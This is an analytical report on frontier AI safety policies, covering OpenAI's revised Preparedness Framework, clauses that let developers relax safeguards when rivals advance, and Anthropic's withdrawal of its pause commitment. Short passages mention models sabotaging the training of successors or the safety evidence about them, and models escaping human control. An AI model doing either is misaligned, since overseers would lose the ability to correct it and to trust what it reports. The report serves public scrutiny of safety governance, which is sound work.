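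OpenAI also promised to publish more about major releases, including the scope of its tests, the results in each tracked category and its reasons for releasing the model, with redactions where necessary. It would also describe the safeguards for models above the High threshold. The framework now covers powerful AI agents that only OpenAI's staff use, and the company promised to investigate employees' reports of violations.

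### Changes missing from OpenAI's list

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that Version 2's list of twelve changes omitted one. In 2023, the company had promised to fine-tune each model, or train it further, for the misuse in question, then test it with all protections removed. This test would show whether a model that is mediocre at hacking could become much better with extra training on hacking tasks. Version 2 requires OpenAI to test a model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, but mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what OpenAI would do before releasing a model's weights.

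OpenAI does test the effects of malicious fine-tuning when it releases a model's weights. For gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, it tested whether such fine-tuning could bring the model up to the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR (2025) reviewed the company's methods and made 17 recommendations. The narrower rule has some logic for a model that stays on OpenAI's servers, since users who can only type prompts cannot retrain it. Version 2 also treats opening a model to fine-tuning by customers as a change that can require a new assessment. The narrower rule leaves out theft, even though someone who stole the weights could fine-tune them at will.

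"OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," Adler wrote, in a post that Goldman and Kahn quoted. He was nevertheless happy overall to see an update, which he noted was probably a lot of work and not strictly required. The nearest entry in OpenAI's list promises "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities, and gives no hint that a duty has shrunk. Other changes are missing too:

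| Promise in December 2023 | Version 2 | In OpenAI's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Test models fine-tuned for misuse | An example of what to do before releasing weights | No |
| Test again whenever effective compute more than doubles | Test before each release the framework covers, and during development if forecasts justify it | No |
| Have independent third parties audit the test results | Use outside evaluators if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and they are available | No |
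| Search continually for unknown types of catastrophic risk | Review the tracked categories periodically | No |
| Hold safety drills, ideally at least once a year | Test the safeguards continuously | Yes |

OpenAI called the list its "key changes" and did not say it was complete. Some of the omitted changes may also be sensible. As OpenAI noted in the same document, reasoning models can gain new abilities without much more training, so a doubling of compute has become a poorer signal of when to test. But OpenAI never gave this as a reason for removing the trigger.

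An undeclared change harms outsiders more than a declared one of the same size. Outsiders cannot watch the tests, so the published text is their main way of holding a developer to its commitments. When OpenAI announced that it was dropping persuasion, it gave reasons, and critics could dispute them within a day. An undeclared change comes with no reasons to dispute, and readers who trust the list of changes will still believe the old protection exists. Once someone finds an omission, outsiders cannot tell whether it was an oversight or concealment, and they have to compare every later revision line by line. OpenAI had also agreed at Seoul to explain such changes in public.

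The critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* alleged that OpenAI had already been ignoring its promises on fine-tuned models and independent audits, and called the new wording on outside review "weaker but more honest". If that is right, version 2 made the text match what the company was already doing, and its actual testing may not have become laxer. The earlier text would also have misled its readers. As late as February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said in an update for the Paris AI summit that the 2023 framework guided the safe deployment of its most advanced models.

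### Fast releases and a missing safety report

OpenAI published the new framework while facing accusations that it had lowered its safety standards to release models faster and had failed to publish timely reports on its testing, according to a news report from that day, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). The critic who compared the two frameworks also wrote that OpenAI had previously rushed tests to finish them before a launch.

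OpenAI gave a partial answer in version 2. It said that because it was releasing better models more often, it needed automated tests that could keep pace, with occasional "deep dives" by human experts to check that the tests measured the right things. Automation can speed up testing without making it worse. But the deep dives are the part most vulnerable to a tight schedule, and version 2 lets the Safety Advisory Group decide when to request one.

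In the same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Version 2 covers "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. Without a report, outsiders had to take the company's word that GPT-4.1 was no more dangerous than models it had already tested, though if that was true, a report might have added little to safety. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that developers had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models. She also thought it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems came closer to posing them.

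### Has OpenAI replaced version 2?

OpenAI published no amended or replacement version of its Preparedness Framework between April 2025 and early December 2026. When it released its legal compliance document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. That August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company "will evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training.

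Version 2 commits OpenAI to reviewing the framework at least once a year, but not to changing it. OpenAI also wrote in it that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and the framework it linked to was still the April 2025 version.

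## How do the clauses work that let a developer relax if competitors advance?

The framework that OpenAI applied to Astra also allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival is less careful. Several other developers have a competitor clause, a provision that makes their safeguards depend on what other developers do. The clauses differ most in what a developer must establish before relaxing its safeguards and whether it must tell anyone.

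OpenAI wrote the most explicit one. It applies when another developer has built or released a system with High or Critical capability in a tracked category, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that category, on these conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
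- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Suppose a rival releases a model that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, and users can easily bypass the model's filters. OpenAI could then relax its own biology filters, but not its safeguards against cyberattacks. It would have to keep its biology filters stronger than the rival's, even if the rival later improved them.

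The conditions constrain OpenAI, but the company interprets them itself. It does not define "comparable" or "meaningfully", or promise that anyone outside the company will check its findings. Safeguards only very slightly stronger than a careless rival's would satisfy the requirement to be more protective.

OpenAI also takes rivals into account in a less conspicuous way. Whenever its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including how well other companies appear to protect models that have crossed the same threshold. This step requires neither rigorous confirmation nor safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, so it might disclose the comparison there. But the group could accept weaker safeguards because of a rival without anyone treating the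 decision as an adjustment under the clause.

### How Anthropic reversed its default

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), traces Anthropic's clause to the "extreme emergency" exception in the company's first policy. Anthropic gave the example of a "clearly bad actor" whom AI could help defend against, and said it would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

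The footnote Anthropic added in October 2024 rested on different reasoning. It applied if any other frontier developer, malicious or not, passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, because the extra risk attributable to it "would be small". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The footnote did not require Anthropic to rigorously confirm the rival's position or to remain safer than the rival.

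Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, replaced the footnote with an appendix on competitors. Two of the commitments in it concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross Anthropic's automated R&D threshold. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research doubles the pace of AI progress. In the current text, Anthropic sets out three scenarios:

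| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close to one | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and deployment as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of the same kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
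| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close race in which one competitor is careless. In that case neither of Anthropic's promises applies, because the first holds only when Anthropic is clearly ahead and the second, to match the others, holds only when all of them have strong measures. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix does not cover, but this is a statement of intent rather than a commitment. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

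Williams and Freund describe the result as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from weaker future safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Under its automated R&D threshold, Anthropic's 2025 policy required at least ASL-4 security for a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. The new policy recommends that the whole industry meet a similar standard, level 4 on the research organisation RAND's five-level scale. Level 4 is meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. For its own models of this kind, Anthropic plans ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of its internal AI development, but it does not promise to reach level 4.

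The reversal matters most when Anthropic cannot tell whether a rival has equivalent safeguards. That uncertainty used to leave the strong requirement in place, and now it leaves the weaker one. Williams and Freund point out that the old footnote had already made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, and that the company did not lower any existing safeguard in version 3. They also praise the upleveling promise, which could encourage developers to copy one another's improvements.

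In the same revision, Anthropic tightened its disclosure rules and required far more of itself before relaxing than the 2024 footnote had. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall risk from its models. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals, it must explain in the report what it knows about their models and safeguards and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of proceeding and its efforts to secure regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

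### Comparisons with rivals at other developers

Williams and colleagues counted thirteen developers with safety frameworks in October 2025, the twelve on METR's list plus Shanghai AI Lab. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk their models add relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still lets the company take rivals into account. Before releasing a model that could be misused, the company may consider whether another public model is equally capable and has less effective safeguards. If so, it can conclude that its own release is less likely to add materially to the risk. It may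 also protect a model's weights less strictly than it recommends if its security matches what others apply to similar models.

This gives Google more freedom than OpenAI has under its clause, because Google does not have to announce that it relied on a rival's weaker safeguards or keep its own release safeguards stronger than the rival's. For models that can accelerate or automate AI research, however, Google does not list competitors among its considerations for release, though it still allows comparison with them for security.

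Meta takes rivals into account earlier, when it classifies a model's risk. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". Another company's model could therefore keep Meta's below the threshold, whereas under OpenAI's clause a rival affects only the safeguards. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. The test could seriously understate the risk if Meta compared a model whose weights anyone can download with an equally capable one that a rival keeps behind filters, since the downloadable model would be much easier to misuse.

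The remaining two frameworks, Microsoft's and Amazon's, are vaguer. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools already available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. Amazon asks whether a model gives "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools such as internet search, but does not say whether those tools include other companies' models. Neither framework explicitly permits lowering safeguards, but under both, a better model from a rival could make a new model look less dangerous.

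### What a developer would have to establish

Comparing a model with a baseline is often reasonable. Because catastrophes are rare and researchers have little evidence for estimating their absolute probability, it is easier to estimate how much risk a model adds. A developer can use as its baseline what people can do without AI, the tools available in a past year, or its own previous model. These baselines don't change when rivals release new products, but a baseline made of competitors' latest models does.

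OpenAI and Anthropic justified their clauses by arguing that, once a rival had released a dangerous model, relaxing their own safeguards would add little to the total risk. To use that argument, a developer would first have to establish that the rival's model had crossed a threshold. That is difficult even for its own models, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. To assess a rival's model, the developer may have to rely on published test results that are incomplete, exaggerated or hard to compare with its own.

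The developer would then have to show that the rival's safeguards were weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders cannot infer all of them from how a model behaves. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous methods for judging even their own protections. A company under commercial pressure may also overrate its own safeguards and underrate a competitor's, and both errors would make relaxing look safer than it is.

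Even with perfect information about the rival, the developer would have to show that total risk would barely change. For misuse, that depends on how attackers behave. A terrorist would have to know that the rival's model could help, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and think the third unlikely to hold. An attacker who had never heard of the rival's model might find a better-known one with weakened filters. Another who knew of both might use each for the parts of a task that the other handles badly.

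The argument is weaker still for accidents. If two companies' models give the same dangerous health advice, more people are harmed than if only one does. Loss of control is similar. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, nearly double the risk from one model. This makes it sensible for Google to leave rivals out of its release decisions for AI research models.

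The best case for relaxing therefore covers only misuse, and only when anyone can already download a well-known, equally capable model and run it without safeguards. Spending heavily to protect weights from thieves makes little sense if they could download an equivalent model for free. The European Union's code of practice appears to allow companies to make comparisons with open models when they set their security, but Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether companies may use such comparisons to relax other safeguards.

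### How small increases add up

Total risk can rise even if every developer follows its own rule. Suppose, as an invented example, that five developers' models together create a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. Each developer may release a new model or relax a safeguard if this raises the total by no more than one-twentieth, measured from a baseline that includes the other developers' latest models.

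The first developer raises the risk from 1% to 1.05%, which its rule permits. The second then raises it from 1.05% to about 1.10%. After all five developers have done this twice, the risk is 1% × 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63%. After four times each, it is about 2.65%, more than double the original, although no single step raised it by more than one-twentieth of the existing risk.

Other rules would give different results:

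| Rule | Highest risk after 10 steps | Highest risk after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Moving baseline: each step may add one-twentieth to the current total | 1.63% | 2.65% |
| Fixed baseline: each developer may add 0.05 percentage points in all | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| Cap: no step may take the total above 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Moving baseline with public notice | 1.63% | 2.65%, unless someone intervenes |

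The fixed baseline stops the increases from compounding because a developer's earlier releases still count against its allowance. With ten developers, though, the risk could reach 1.5%. A cap on the total prevents this, and in the example it would block the fourth full-sized step. But someone has to estimate the total and decide which developers may use the remaining room, and a single company cannot do that for its competitors. Public notice lets a regulator or outside researcher add up the increases if developers publish figures or enough detail to estimate them, but it does not block any increase by itself.

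The example assumes that developers use their whole allowance and that the risks accumulate. The total would rise much less if attackers gained nothing from a second or third model, and better defences in the wider world could also reduce it. But the frameworks do not specify how large an increase is acceptable, and a company looking only at its latest decision would not notice the cumulative rise. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem, in contrast to a sudden race to the bottom, in which one company lowers its safeguards and the others quickly follow.

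Some frameworks already use fixed baselines, but only to decide whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline for biological weapons, and Google sets its misuse thresholds relative to a world without generative AI. Both companies consider competitors' latest models when they judge whether safeguards are good enough, so standards could still slip at that stage.

Of the three companies, Anthropic commits to the most public disclosure. In its Risk Reports, it must discuss the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and acknowledge when a model poses significant risk even if Anthropic's contribution to the total is small. None of the three sets a cap on the combined risk from all developers' models.

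### The case for relaxing, and the case against

Anthropic makes the best argument for taking competitors into account. If a careful developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and might have less influence over policy. A rule that required a developer to pause regardless of what others did could therefore leave the world less safe.

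Writing such a clause can also be more honest than making an unconditional promise that the company would abandon under pressure. The public learns in advance when the company might relax, and OpenAI's clause requires it to admit when it has done so. Safeguards can be slow and expensive to build, and they may not be worth building if they only send dangerous users to an equivalent model.

However, the argument about losing the lead supports continued development much better than it supports weaker protection for a released model. A company can keep up with its rivals in research and still refuse to help novices make weapons. To justify relaxing its filters, it would have to show that those filters were holding it back or had become useless, and having a careless rival does not establish either.

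The strongest objection is that these clauses allow the least careful developer to lower everyone else's standards. If each company expects the others to relax after one defection, it has less reason to invest in safeguards that it may soon abandon. OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, which limits how far its standard can fall, but that standard still falls with the rival's. Comparison can instead raise standards if the developer measures itself against good practice. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art, and Anthropic's upleveling promise has a similar aim. By contrast, Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

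Clauses like these also give a company an incentive to understate the risk it adds. Williams and Freund made this point about Anthropic's old footnote, arguing that the company would have had this incentive if it had kept its promise to pause and relied on the footnote to avoid pausing. Version 3 requires more people to approve such a judgment, but Anthropic still makes it. An outside regulator that could verify rivals' safeguards and enforce a common minimum would remove much of the need for a competitor clause. Anthropic says that third-party governance of all frontier developers is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations.

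### Has any developer invoked a clause?

As of early December 2026, no developer is publicly known to have lowered its safeguards under a competitor clause. Anthropic could have relied on its footnote in February, but it rewrote the policy instead and withdrew its commitment to pause. In July, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones move ahead, "has not yet arisen".

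OpenAI had an obvious opportunity to use its competitor clause when Astra approached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that OpenAI slowed training and strengthened safeguards, and it does not cite competitors as a reason to do less. After confirming in September that Astra had reached the threshold, OpenAI again called for stronger safeguards.

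The lack of announcements is stronger evidence that OpenAI has not used its clause than that Google has not. OpenAI's framework requires it to announce any use of the clause, although it could have taken rivals into account in its ordinary reviews. Google can let a competitor's weaker safeguards influence a release without having to announce it, so outsiders cannot tell from its silence whether this has happened.

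## Why did Anthropic withdraw its commitment to pause?

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, rather than keep it and rely on the 2024 footnote if a careless rival got ahead. The company argued that one firm could not implement the hardest safeguards alone, and that stopping while others carried on could make the world less safe. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post in his own name. He thought the old policy pressured Anthropic to misjudge its own models.

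### What version 3.0 removed

In version 2.2, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That implied a pause whenever the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no such sentence. It sets out what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do, and recommends measures for the whole industry that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" by itself.

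| What AI systems could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Significantly help expert-backed teams to make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, which probably requires security at about RAND level 4 |
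| Carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Describe the models, the monitoring and the overall risk in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that the models will not do this |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Pursue security research, logging and tests of the models' behaviour | Make strong arguments about outside attackers, insiders and the models themselves, again with about RAND level 4 |

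Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations in the first and third rows but doesn't guarantee it. The gap is widest in the second and fourth rows, where a state might want to steal the model. Williams and Freund equate RAND level 4 with the old policy's ASL-4 security standard, and conclude that Anthropic has weakened its commitments on future security.

Anthropic also stopped setting higher ASLs in advance. It still uses the term for safeguards already in place, but found listing the controls for future models "overly rigid". It now prefers to state what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument must cover. This lets developers adopt better methods as they appear, but makes failure harder to recognise, because a missing control is easier to spot than a weak argument. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument.

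Anthropic added sabotage to its list of risks and removed radiological and nuclear weapons, along with references to cyber operations. Adding sabotage tightened the policy, since a model used throughout an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals, and suggested that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Removing cyber operations made little practical difference, because under the old policy Anthropic had only promised to keep assessing the risk and had set no threshold for it. But the timing looks poor, given OpenAI's announcement about Astra's cyber abilities some six months later.

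### Does Anthropic's argument hold?

Anthropic's first argument is that it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its announcement of version 3.0, the company described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high, because a model may answer questions well without enabling anyone to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

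There is good evidence that the test results were ambiguous. Karnofsky wrote that nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. This ambiguity explains why Anthropic could not use a crossed threshold to persuade governments and competitors to act, but it is a weaker reason for dropping a promise to pause. Since version 2.0, the policy had required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise, so the policy already covered doubtful cases. Even if a pause based on ambiguous tests did not convince others of the danger, it might still protect the public from the model being tested.

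Anthropic's next premise is that the government help it had hoped for had not come. By 2026, it saw policymakers prioritizing competitiveness and economic growth, and little federal progress on safety in the United States. The laws in California, New York and the European Union that Anthropic counts among its policy's successes are partial exceptions. Karnofsky thought no regulation had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause in stated circumstances.

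This was a fair description of Washington in February 2026, but it does not explain why Anthropic changed its policy then. Karnofsky himself called the poor prospects for regulation old news. Critics added that an AI company helps shape the political climate it complains about. I.M.J. McInnis, in one of the many responses collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argued that developers have a responsibility to build political will by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Williams and Freund argued more mildly that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for it. Anthropic's chief executive has since gone further, proposing principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

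The company also argued that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible without collective action. It quoted a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes security level 5 as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. The quotation supports the argument less than it seems to, because level 5 is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, while the standard Anthropic moved into its recommendations is roughly level 4.

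Karnofsky offers more relevant evidence. He reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. On this account, the main obstacle was a lack of time. But a pause commitment is meant for exactly this situation, in which the models arrive before the protections. Karnofsky's evidence shows that keeping the promise would have severely delayed Anthropic's development work. Whether Anthropic should have accepted that delay depends on what a pause would have achieved.

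### Would pausing alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic thinks that if it paused, less careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Mowshowitz).

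Karnofsky expects a pause by Anthropic to go wrong. Some companies not far behind the frontier would see it as an opportunity. In the political environment of early 2026, Anthropic would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and its competitors would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks a company is more credible when it calls for everyone to slow down if it looks likely to win, much as the stronger player is better placed to offer a draw.

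He thinks a unilateral pause could become the right choice, and he has a private document on the circumstances that might justify one. But he doubts that anyone could write those circumstances down now as a reliable rule, because so much would depend on the politics of the moment and on which evidence people found convincing.

These forecasts are reasonable but uncertain. Whether a pause helps depends on how quickly competitors could catch up, how much safety research requires the newest models, and how governments would react. Williams and Freund are more hopeful about that reaction. They think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to address the collective problem. Mowshowitz worries that when a leading safety-minded company endorses the logic of a race, others become less willing to make sacrifices of their own.

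The argument also has no obvious limit, because any developer that considers itself more careful than one of its rivals can use it, however dangerous its next model is. It is therefore a better reason for adding an exception to a promise than for withdrawing the promise. Anthropic had such an exception in its 2024 footnote, and the appendix on competitors in version 3.0 still commits the company to delays in a few situations.

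Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the exception. He decided against it partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans, one built around achievable goals and the other around whatever would make the risk very low. He also doubted that invoking the footnote would alarm anyone, and he thought other developers might learn from it that a company can drop its commitments once they become inconvenient enough. He preferred to revise the policy openly and early, which is more honest than waiting until a dangerous launch, though competitors could draw much the same lesson from the revision.

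### The pressure not to find danger

Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea for the old policy in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the rewrite the following month. He is married to Anthropic's president, so he is not a disinterested source, but some of what he discloses is unflattering to the company.

He says the main reason for the change was that the old policy had design flaws, and that neither a high level of present risk nor new pessimism about regulation prompted it. The policy would require Anthropic to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds. He thought this could do the company extreme damage with little public benefit. This created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable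 decisions, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

This is a serious flaw, because Anthropic had the most discretion when deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold. But it does not mean the company had to drop the pause. The pressure arises because the same company makes the finding and faces the consequences. Anthropic could have reduced those consequences, as it did, or given more of the decision to outsiders who would not face them. Karnofsky regards outside review as promising but too untested for a firm commitment at current capability levels.

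He also describes how the policy affected people's work. The clearest success was the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Installing them required cooperation from researchers, product engineers, staff who deal with customers, and partners that offer Claude on their own platforms. Many of these people had other priorities, but they all knew from the policy that the company's leaders wanted the filters installed. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not otherwise have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on these subjects, though he is unsure that the result was worth all the effort.

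The policy's effect on security was more mixed. It led Anthropic to hire and build more, but also to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Karnofsky fears that routine security suffered. Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 was supposed to stop skilled employees with authorised access from stealing model weights. Karnofsky thinks that goal was unrealistic in the time available. His view gives some support to critics who suspected that Anthropic narrowed the insider rule in May 2025 because it could not meet a stricter one, although he does not give that explanation himself.

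Preparing for ASL-4 went worse. The goals were so distant that staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline didn't come soon. Karnofsky concluded that targets motivate work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He gives the example of running five kilometres, which he would do faster if he were trying to beat his own record than if he were trying to beat the world record.

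That is a good argument for setting nearer goals, but they may not work as well without the threat of a pause. Karnofsky believes the old policy worked mostly because Anthropic declared its goals publicly and its leaders would be annoyed if the company missed them. But when Anthropic built its ASL-3 safeguards, it faced both the embarrassment of failing and a rule that made its next models depend on success, so that one case cannot show which mattered more.

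### What Anthropic put in its place

The firmest commitment in version 3.0 is to keep the existing ASL-3 protections. Anthropic may change the details, but the measures must remain at least as robust, with filters no weaker than the first ones it deployed. The commitment does not require Anthropic to strengthen security as its models become more attractive to thieves.

Anthropic now relies on Risk Reports for much of what the pause was meant to do. The reports cover every model Anthropic has released, and models used only inside the company if they pose significant additional risk. That includes any internal model that does fully autonomous research on a large scale. If Anthropic finds between reports that it is using such a model, it must publish a discussion of the risks within 30 days. Covering internal models is an improvement over reports tied to public launches, because a dangerous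 model can do harm before release, for example through theft or sabotage.

In each report, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk, and discuss whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision, and no finding in a report obliges them to stop. Anthropic could report that a model poses a serious risk, explain why it is going ahead, and still comply fully with its policy. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would provoke the same reaction as deploying a model in breach of a promise to pause.

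The Frontier Safety Roadmap is Anthropic's public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic grades its progress and says it will "strive to avoid" weakening a goal only because it cannot meet it. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of the goals by launching "moonshot" research projects on security and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

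A later result is more impressive. Anthropic had aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched everyone combined in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who get past its filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. The target was a meaningful one, since Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence of meeting it, but the company both chose the goal and judged the result.

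Version 3.0 requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model past the automated R&D threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. They receive an almost complete report and may publish criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

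Karnofsky gives practical reasons for the narrow trigger. A reviewer would see secret information and speak with great authority about it, and Anthropic could not easily rebut an unfair review without revealing it. Suitable reviewers are also scarce, partly because Anthropic's employees have many friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the work. He admitted that the threshold should ideally be lower, and was already trying to arrange reviews that the policy did not require. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic is for now "grading its own homework", and that it could help to create reviewing organisations by committing to work with them.

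### From version 3.1 to version 3.4

Anthropic amended the new policy four times between April and July 2026. In version 3.1, it stated that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought fit, even if the policy did not require it. Anthropic said this had already been true of version 3.0, which is correct, since a company can pause without a policy that allows it. The statement clarified that the appendix did not list the only grounds for a delay. Anthropic used this freedom in November, when it paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

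Version 3.2, about four weeks later, clearly tightened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust new powers. Until then, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust on the choice of reviewers. Now it needs the Trust's approval to appoint any reviewer, and the Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report even if neither of the usual conditions holds. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly on training, tests and safeguards. However, a review that the Trust requests may stay private and may cover only part of a report.

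In version 3.3, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying that the new wording better tracks the threat. Previously, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a capable team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now it must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a weapon without recruiting one. This raises the threshold, because replacing an expert is harder than giving significant help, but the threshold is also lower in that damage comparable to COVID-19 now suffices. Anthropic also suggests comparing the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023, so that a new model doesn't seem harmless just because it adds little to models released since then. It is hard to say whether a model will now reach the threshold earlier or later than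 it would have under the old wording.

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, narrowed staff access to Risk Reports. Anthropic had promised to show the complete reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now has to show them to at least 200 employees, while other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. The company gave its growth as one reason, and said some information was both important to the assessment and too sensitive to circulate widely.

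That is plausible, since every additional reader could leak the report. But the change also loosens one of the few checks on the company's self-assessment. In version 3.0, Anthropic pointed out that many employees would see the full report and could object if the public version left out too much. Two hundred readers may still be enough to provide this check, but the policy does not specify how Anthropic will choose them.

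Version 3.4 also made smaller changes. It requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public version and try to give a brief reason for it, which Anthropic was already doing. It allows Anthropic to leave out developments from the 30 days before publication, and to divide an outside review among several specialists so that no single reviewer has to read the whole report. Version 3.4 was still the latest version Anthropic listed in early December 2026.

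### How binding was the old promise?

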